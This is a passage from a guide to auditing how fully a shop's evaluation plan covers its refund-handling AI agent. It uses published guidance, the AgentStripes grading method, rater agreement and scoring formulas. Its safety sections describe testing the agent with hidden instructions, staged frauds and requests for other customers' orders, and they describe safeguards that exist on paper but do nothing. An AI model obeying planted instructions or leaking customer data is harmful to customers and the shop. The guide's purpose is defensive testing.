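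Plausible reasons for leaving something out are often wrong. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist for machine-learning systems by Breck, Cai and colleagues, describes interviews with 36 teams at Google. One team was sure that its speech system could not be biased because it handled only sound waves, or "vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked whether it worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had not considered this. Several other teams did not check their own data because they assumed a larger team upstream would notice any problem. But the larger team might have had different requirements and missed errors that mattered to the smaller one.

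The shop will hear similar arguments for skipping tests. Fairness still needs testing even if the agent never sees a customer's ethnicity, because the agent sees how the customer writes, which can hint at it. The claim that the supplier already tests for something is acceptable only if the supplier hands over the results.

### What official guidance covers

A shop might prefer to take its list of tests from a public body, but the official guidance leaves gaps.

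IMDA has the most detailed advice on agents. Before deployment, it recommends testing whether the agent completes its task, follows procedures and asks for human approval when required, calls the right tools with the right permissions and inputs, and handles errors and edge cases. It also recommends testing the whole workflow, repeating tests with small changes, and using an environment close to the real one. These recommendations fall under five of the nine dimensions: task completion, trajectory quality, tool use, reliability and safety. IMDA's testing advice doesn't include latency, running cost, user satisfaction or economic value. Elsewhere in the guide, IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, including how often staff override the agent and how quickly they respond. For general testing methods, it refers readers to its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety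 and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines based partly on tests by more than 30 companies.

NIST's draft guide AI 800-2, published in January 2026, covers agents but only one type of evaluation, the automated benchmark. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. A comment from Princeton University notes that the draft concentrates on what models can do, and urges NIST to treat reliability as a main objective too.

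NAAIMES (2026) is a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, which includes the UK AI Security Institute. It excludes agent evaluations, although many of its practices apply to them, and refers readers to the NIST draft, an example protocol by METR and the Princeton reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. It also excludes both attempts to break an AI system's safeguards and the interpretation of results.

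A plan could therefore follow all this guidance and still score 0 for economic value. The guidance is more useful as a check on individual dimensions. For example, IMDA's point about permissions could prompt the shop to test whether its agent can open other customers' orders.

### Gathering the evidence

The folder should contain the task files, grading rules, logs, results and study designs, each marked with its date and the agent's version. The auditor also records where each piece of evidence comes from. Naik and colleagues offer a useful scale for this in AgentStripes, their method for grading released agents. They rate each of 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and separately grade the evidence for each rating.

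| Grade | Source of the evidence | Credit | For the rule that refunds above $100 need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None that anyone could assess | 0 | The supplier gives no answer |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | The manual describes the rule |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | The code contains an approval step |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | The supplier's logs show the agent waiting |
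| E4 | A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | The shop can repeat the supplier's test |
| E5a | The assessor's own test environment | 1.00 | The shop stages large refunds itself |
| E5b | Tests independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 | An outside laboratory stages them |

The difference between E2 and E3 matters because the code may contain an approval step that a setting switches off in production. Naik and colleagues chose the credits themselves and have not calibrated them, so the shop should use the grades without the credits. It can also adopt their expiry rules. A result applies only to the version tested, and anyone reusing one after twelve months has to assess it again.

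Missing evidence needs its own mark. When Naik and colleagues tried their method on 30 public agents, they could not determine a level for 12 of them. The language models acting as judges had seen only a selection of each agent's files, and every missing rating that affected a level concerned existing material outside that selection. The agents may have had the safeguards in question. The same problem arises in a coverage audit when a supplier says it has tested reliability but won't send the results. The auditor can then rate reliability as "0 to 2, not seen" and report the total as a range, which for the shop's plan would be 9 to 11 points out of 18. The shop should base its decision on the lower figure, since it can't justify a launch with evidence it hasn't seen.

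Logs deserve particular attention because they can show why an agent made a mistake. IMDA describes a trial in which an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details the application did not need. By reading the agent's reasoning at each step, the testers found that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it knew. This showed them how to make the instructions more specific, which final scores alone would not have done.

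### Rating the refund plan

The two raters use the same 0-to-2 scale and folder, and don't discuss the plan until both have finished. The first rater's results are below.

| Dimension | Needed | What the plan contains | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 2 | 50 past tickets; a program checks the final state of the payment system | 2 |
| Trajectory quality | 2 | Nothing; the software deletes each log after scoring the tool calls | 0 |
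| Tool use | 2 | A comparison of every call and its arguments with the correct ones | 2 |
| Reliability | 2 | One run per ticket | 0 |
| Latency | 1 | Median and 95th-percentile times | 2 |
| Running cost | 1 | Cost per completed refund, including failed runs | 2 |
| Safety | 2 | A published set of hidden instructions, but no staged frauds and no procedure for incidents | 1 |
| Human-centred factors | 2 | A satisfaction score from a language model that plays the customer | 0 |
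| Economic value | 2 | Token costs only | 0 |

The second rater agrees with the first on eight of the nine dimensions but gives human-centred factors a 1, because the plan does measure satisfaction in some way. This one disagreement changes the overall score considerably, as the calculations below show, even though agreement is high. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With only nine ratings, a list of the disagreements is more informative than an agreement statistic.

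The raters settle the point by rereading the written conditions for a simulated customer. One condition is a comparison with real people, which the plan doesn't include, so the rating is 0. If the conditions had not settled the point, a third person would have had to decide and record the reason.

### How far raters agree

Nobody has published agreement figures for coverage ratings of whole evaluation plans, but figures exist for similar tasks. To check their language model, Rystrøm and colleagues had two people label each of 54 papers. They report Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, and consider values above about 0.6 moderately reliable.

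| Does the benchmark … | Between people | Between people and the model |
|---|---|---|
| test linked tasks that form a process? | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| use realistic tasks? | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| test public-sector work? | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| report cost? | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| report fairness? | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The researchers who labelled the papers had written the definitions and tried out the questions beforehand, yet they often disagreed about whether a paper measured fairness at all. Two employees with a one-page rubric are unlikely to agree more often. The language model labelled benchmarks as testing a process about three times as often as people did (27.3 against 8.8 per cent), so a shop that wants to use a model as its second rater should compare it with a person on each dimension separately.

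Simple percentages can overstate agreement because reviewers sometimes agree by chance. The reviewers who worked with Jafari Meimandi and colleagues agreed on 85 per cent of papers when deciding which to include. If each accepted about 61 per cent of the papers, the share finally included, they would have agreed on 52 per cent by chance. Correcting for this gives (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. This figure measures agreement only on which papers to include, not on what each paper measured.

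The most useful result for an auditor comes from AgentStripes, where the level given to an agent depended on which files the judges saw. Three language-model judges rated each of the 30 agents, and a new panel of three later repeated the work. When both panels had the same files, 27 of the 30 levels matched. In an earlier comparison of 22 agents, the panels had different selections of files for most agents, and only 11 levels matched, which is no better than chance. The judges still gave similar ratings to the capabilities that both panels could assess. The levels differed mainly because one panel could assess some capabilities that the other could not see.

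All the judges came from one family of models, and no people rated the agents, so human raters may differ more. If the two raters collect evidence separately, they may disagree because they have read different files, so they should agree on the contents of the folder before they start. If one of them later finds another document, both should rate the affected dimension again.

### Three totals for one plan

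CHAI gives no formula for its coverage measure, so the auditor has to choose one. The simplest is the total points divided by the maximum, which gives the refund plan 9 out of 18, or 50 per cent.

Six of the nine dimensions are technical, however, so a plan with only technical tests could get 67 per cent this way. An alternative is to calculate a percentage for each family and average the four:

- technical: 8 of 12 points, 67 per cent
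- safety: 1 of 2 points, 50 per cent
- human-centred: 0 per cent
- economic: 0 per cent

The average across the four families is 29 per cent. The lowest family score is 0, which could also be used as the total. If the raters had accepted the simulated satisfaction score as partial coverage, the total would have been 56 per cent and the family average 42 per cent, but the lowest family score would still have been 0. The shop could therefore report the same plan's coverage as anything from 0 to 56 per cent.

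Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a weighted sum. Their formula combines scores from 0 to 1 for technical (T), human-centred (H), temporal (R) and contextual (C) performance, and they suggest these weights for high-stakes uses:

U = 0.3 T + 0.25 H + 0.2 R + 0.25 C

In the paper's example, a system scores 0.9 for T but only 0.2 for H and R, and its total is 0.55. The paper doesn't give the contextual score, C, but the other three terms add up to 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.36, so C must be 0.19 ÷ 0.25 = 0.76. If C were also 0.2, the total would be 0.41. The system looks mediocre rather than poor only because of its high C score.

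This formula measures how well a system performs, but an auditor could also use it to measure coverage. If reliability counts as temporal, and safety and economic value as contextual, the refund plan gets 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 30 per cent. Like any sum, the formula lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another. A plan with a 0 for safety and a 2 for everything else would get 89 per cent of the points and a family average of 75 per cent. Different weights would change these figures but would not prevent the offsetting.

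### Taking the minimum

Breck and colleagues' checklist has 28 tests in four sections: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. The team adds up its points within each section and takes the lowest total as its final score, so a team with excellent data tests but no monitoring gets 0.

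They acknowledge that one person's work may not show up in the score. A minimum reveals that something is missing, but it is poor at showing progress. Under the refund plan, for example, the shop could repeat all its tests, stage 100 frauds and improve its logs, and the minimum would remain at 0 until the shop also studied people and costs.

The extra half-point for automation would also suit agents badly. It makes sense for software tests, which engineers should run after every change. But a study with real customers can't run automatically, so it would seldom earn full marks, while a test with simulated customers easily could.

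### Gates

AgentStripes combines a score with gates, which are requirements that a good score elsewhere cannot replace. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each capability earns (rating ÷ 3) × evidence credit. An adequate safeguard found in the code earns 2/3 × 0.70, or 0.47. A strong one that is only documented earns 3/3 × 0.50, or 0.50.
2. The score is the weighted average of these credits, multiplied by 100. Capabilities whose failure could do more harm have weights of up to 3. Every 12.5 points earn one level, called a stripe, up to seven.
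3. The gates then limit the result. An agent stays at 0 stripes if it lacks one of four basics, such as documentation of its purpose. It gets at most 1 if any of six safety capabilities is less than adequate, and at most 2 until somebody has demonstrated the safety behaviours in actual runs.

Suppose the refund agent scores 55, enough for four stripes, but nothing restricts its payments. The safety gate limits it to one stripe. If the engineers add an approval step, the agent gets two stripes. If the supplier's own runs then show that this step and the other safety behaviours work, it gets all four.

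To test which parts of the method matter, Naik and colleagues randomly changed the weights, credits and stripe widths 2,000 times. No more than one of the 30 final levels changed each time, but lowering the safety gate's requirement from "adequate" to "basic" changed 13. Audit designers should therefore spend more time discussing the minimum requirements than whether safety deserves a weight of 0.25 or 0.3.

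The thresholds in AgentStripes are a matter of the developers' judgement, and nobody has shown that agents with more stripes cause less harm. None of the 30 agents got more than two stripes, because the study used only code and documentation. Naik and colleagues advise against using a level to approve an agent for deployment. The shop can borrow the idea of a gate, but it has to set its own requirements.

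Safety can also stay outside the total, as it does in the Princeton reliability study. This makes the most sense for the refund agent. The shop reports all nine ratings and how many fall short of what it needs, and it doesn't launch while safety is below 2. It may use the total to follow progress, but not to decide whether to launch. By this rule, the plan falls short on trajectory quality, reliability, safety, human-centred factors and economic value, and the extra points for latency and running cost don't change that.

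### The next three tests

The shop ranks the gaps by how much harm each could hide, whether the shop could undo that harm, and whether a bad test result would change its decision. It then estimates the cost of each test, using $2 per run and $30 per hour of staff time.

**Safety.** The shop runs the safety tests set out earlier, including the 100 staged frauds. It also tests for a risk missing from its list, that the agent will reveal one customer's orders to another. IMDA describes how a company tested whether an internal agent kept data from employees without access to it. The testers logged in to restricted accounts, asked indirectly about other departments and compared the replies with those given to authorised users. The shop adapts this test by having a logged-in customer ask about other people's orders in 50 conversations. The safety tests take about 700 runs and cost about $1,400,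 plus about $1,000 to write the frauds. The shop also writes a procedure for incidents, so its safety score rises from 1 to 2.

The shop does the 750 reliability runs described earlier and keeps every log. A program checks whether the agent ever pays before confirming the customer's identity and reading the policy, and an employee reads 50 of the logs. This costs about $1,800 and raises the scores for reliability and trajectory quality from 0 to 2 each.

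In the pilot, the shop runs the eight-week studies of 12 employees and 400 customers outlined earlier. It also records the minutes spent, corrections made and money lost with and without the agent, so the pilot covers both human-centred factors and economic value. The planted errors, questionnaires and one day a week for someone to run the study cost about $2,600 in total.

| After … | Total | Average of families | Lowest family | Dimensions below the need |
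|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original plan | 50% | 29% | 0% | 5 |
| Adding the safety tests | 56% | 42% | 0% | 4 |
| Adding repeated runs with logs | 78% | 50% | 0% | 2 |
| Adding the pilot | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Repeated runs would add the most points for the money, four for $1,800, while the safety tests add one point for $2,400. The safety tests still come first because anyone who hears about a successful fraud can repeat it, and the shop is unlikely to get the money back. They also have to come before the pilot, which involves real payments. If 30 of the 100 frauds succeed, the shop can put off paying for the other tests until its engineers have fixed the agent.

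The pilot should begin with more human control than the shop eventually wants, so staff approve every payment at first. IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and gives the example of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It planned to extend them to other agencies after building central logging and further controls. In the last weeks of the pilot, the shop lets the agent pay small refunds without approval, because otherwise it would have no evidence about the level of autonomy it wants to approve.

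A test that is only planned can earn a 2 when the auditor rates the plan, but the auditor has to confirm before launch that the shop ran it. Even with full coverage, the pilot may show that staff miss most wrong refunds or that the agent costs more than it saves, and the shop would then have good reason not to launch.

### How people can game a coverage score

The safety tests raised the total from 50 to 56 per cent and the family average from 29 to 42 per cent. Counting the simulated satisfaction score as partial coverage would have raised both figures by the same amount without any new tests. Other changes made only on paper would raise them even more.

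| Change on paper | Total | Average of families | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 29% | – |
| Accept the simulated customer as partial | 56% | 42% | No comparison with real people |
| Name hidden instructions as the only risk, and add severity figures and an incident procedure | 56% | 42% | No mention of customers who lie |
| Split tool use into "choice of tool" and "arguments" | 55% | 30% | More dimensions than on the dated list |
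| Leave reliability and trajectory quality out as "no data" | 64% | 38% | A maximum below 18 points |
| Declare human-centred and economic factors "not applicable" | 64% | 58% | Reasons written after the ratings, or reasons about cost |

An auditor who compares the final report with the dated list from the second step will notice most of these. The ratings for each dimension should also appear next to any percentage, because 58 per cent looks much less impressive when the reader can see that two families are missing.

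Scoring rules are sometimes too generous. In the first published version of AgentStripes, some capabilities could raise an agent's score, but lacking them couldn't lower it. One was least privilege, an important safeguard that means giving an agent no more access than its task requires. Naik and colleagues found this problem in their own review and specified a correction for the next version. They also disclose that they had changed the rules after seeing earlier results. One change, to how missing evidence counts, accounts for most of the increase in agents with zero stripes, from none to nine. That change made the method stricter, but a company that revises its rules halfway through an audit is more likely to make them more lenient.

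Gaming is harder to detect when the test or safeguard exists but does nothing. Naik and colleagues mention an approval step that approves everything by default, a step limit too high to matter, and documentation of safeguards that nobody built. The auditor can expose these only by running the agent. For instance, the shop can request a $150 refund and see whether anyone has to approve it.

It is also possible to claim a 2 from a very small test. AgentStripes requires its own safety demonstrations to include at least 20 cases of hidden instructions that the developer has not seen, and at least ten tool failures, each repeated five times or more without one unsafe result. These are sensible minimums for a supplier's evidence, but they don't prove much about rare failures. If no attack succeeds in 20 different cases, the true success rate could still be as high as 17 per cent, and repeating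 the same 20 cases does little to narrow this down.

Finally, the auditor should rerun some of the supplier's tests, chosen at random. If a supplier invented 10 of 50 logs, a sample of 10 would include at least one of them 92 per cent of the time. A different result on the rerun doesn't prove dishonesty, because agents vary from run to run. The auditor should look for things that ordinary variation can't explain, such as a call to a tool the agent doesn't have, an order number that was never in the test database, or a log dated earlier than the agent version that supposedly produced it.
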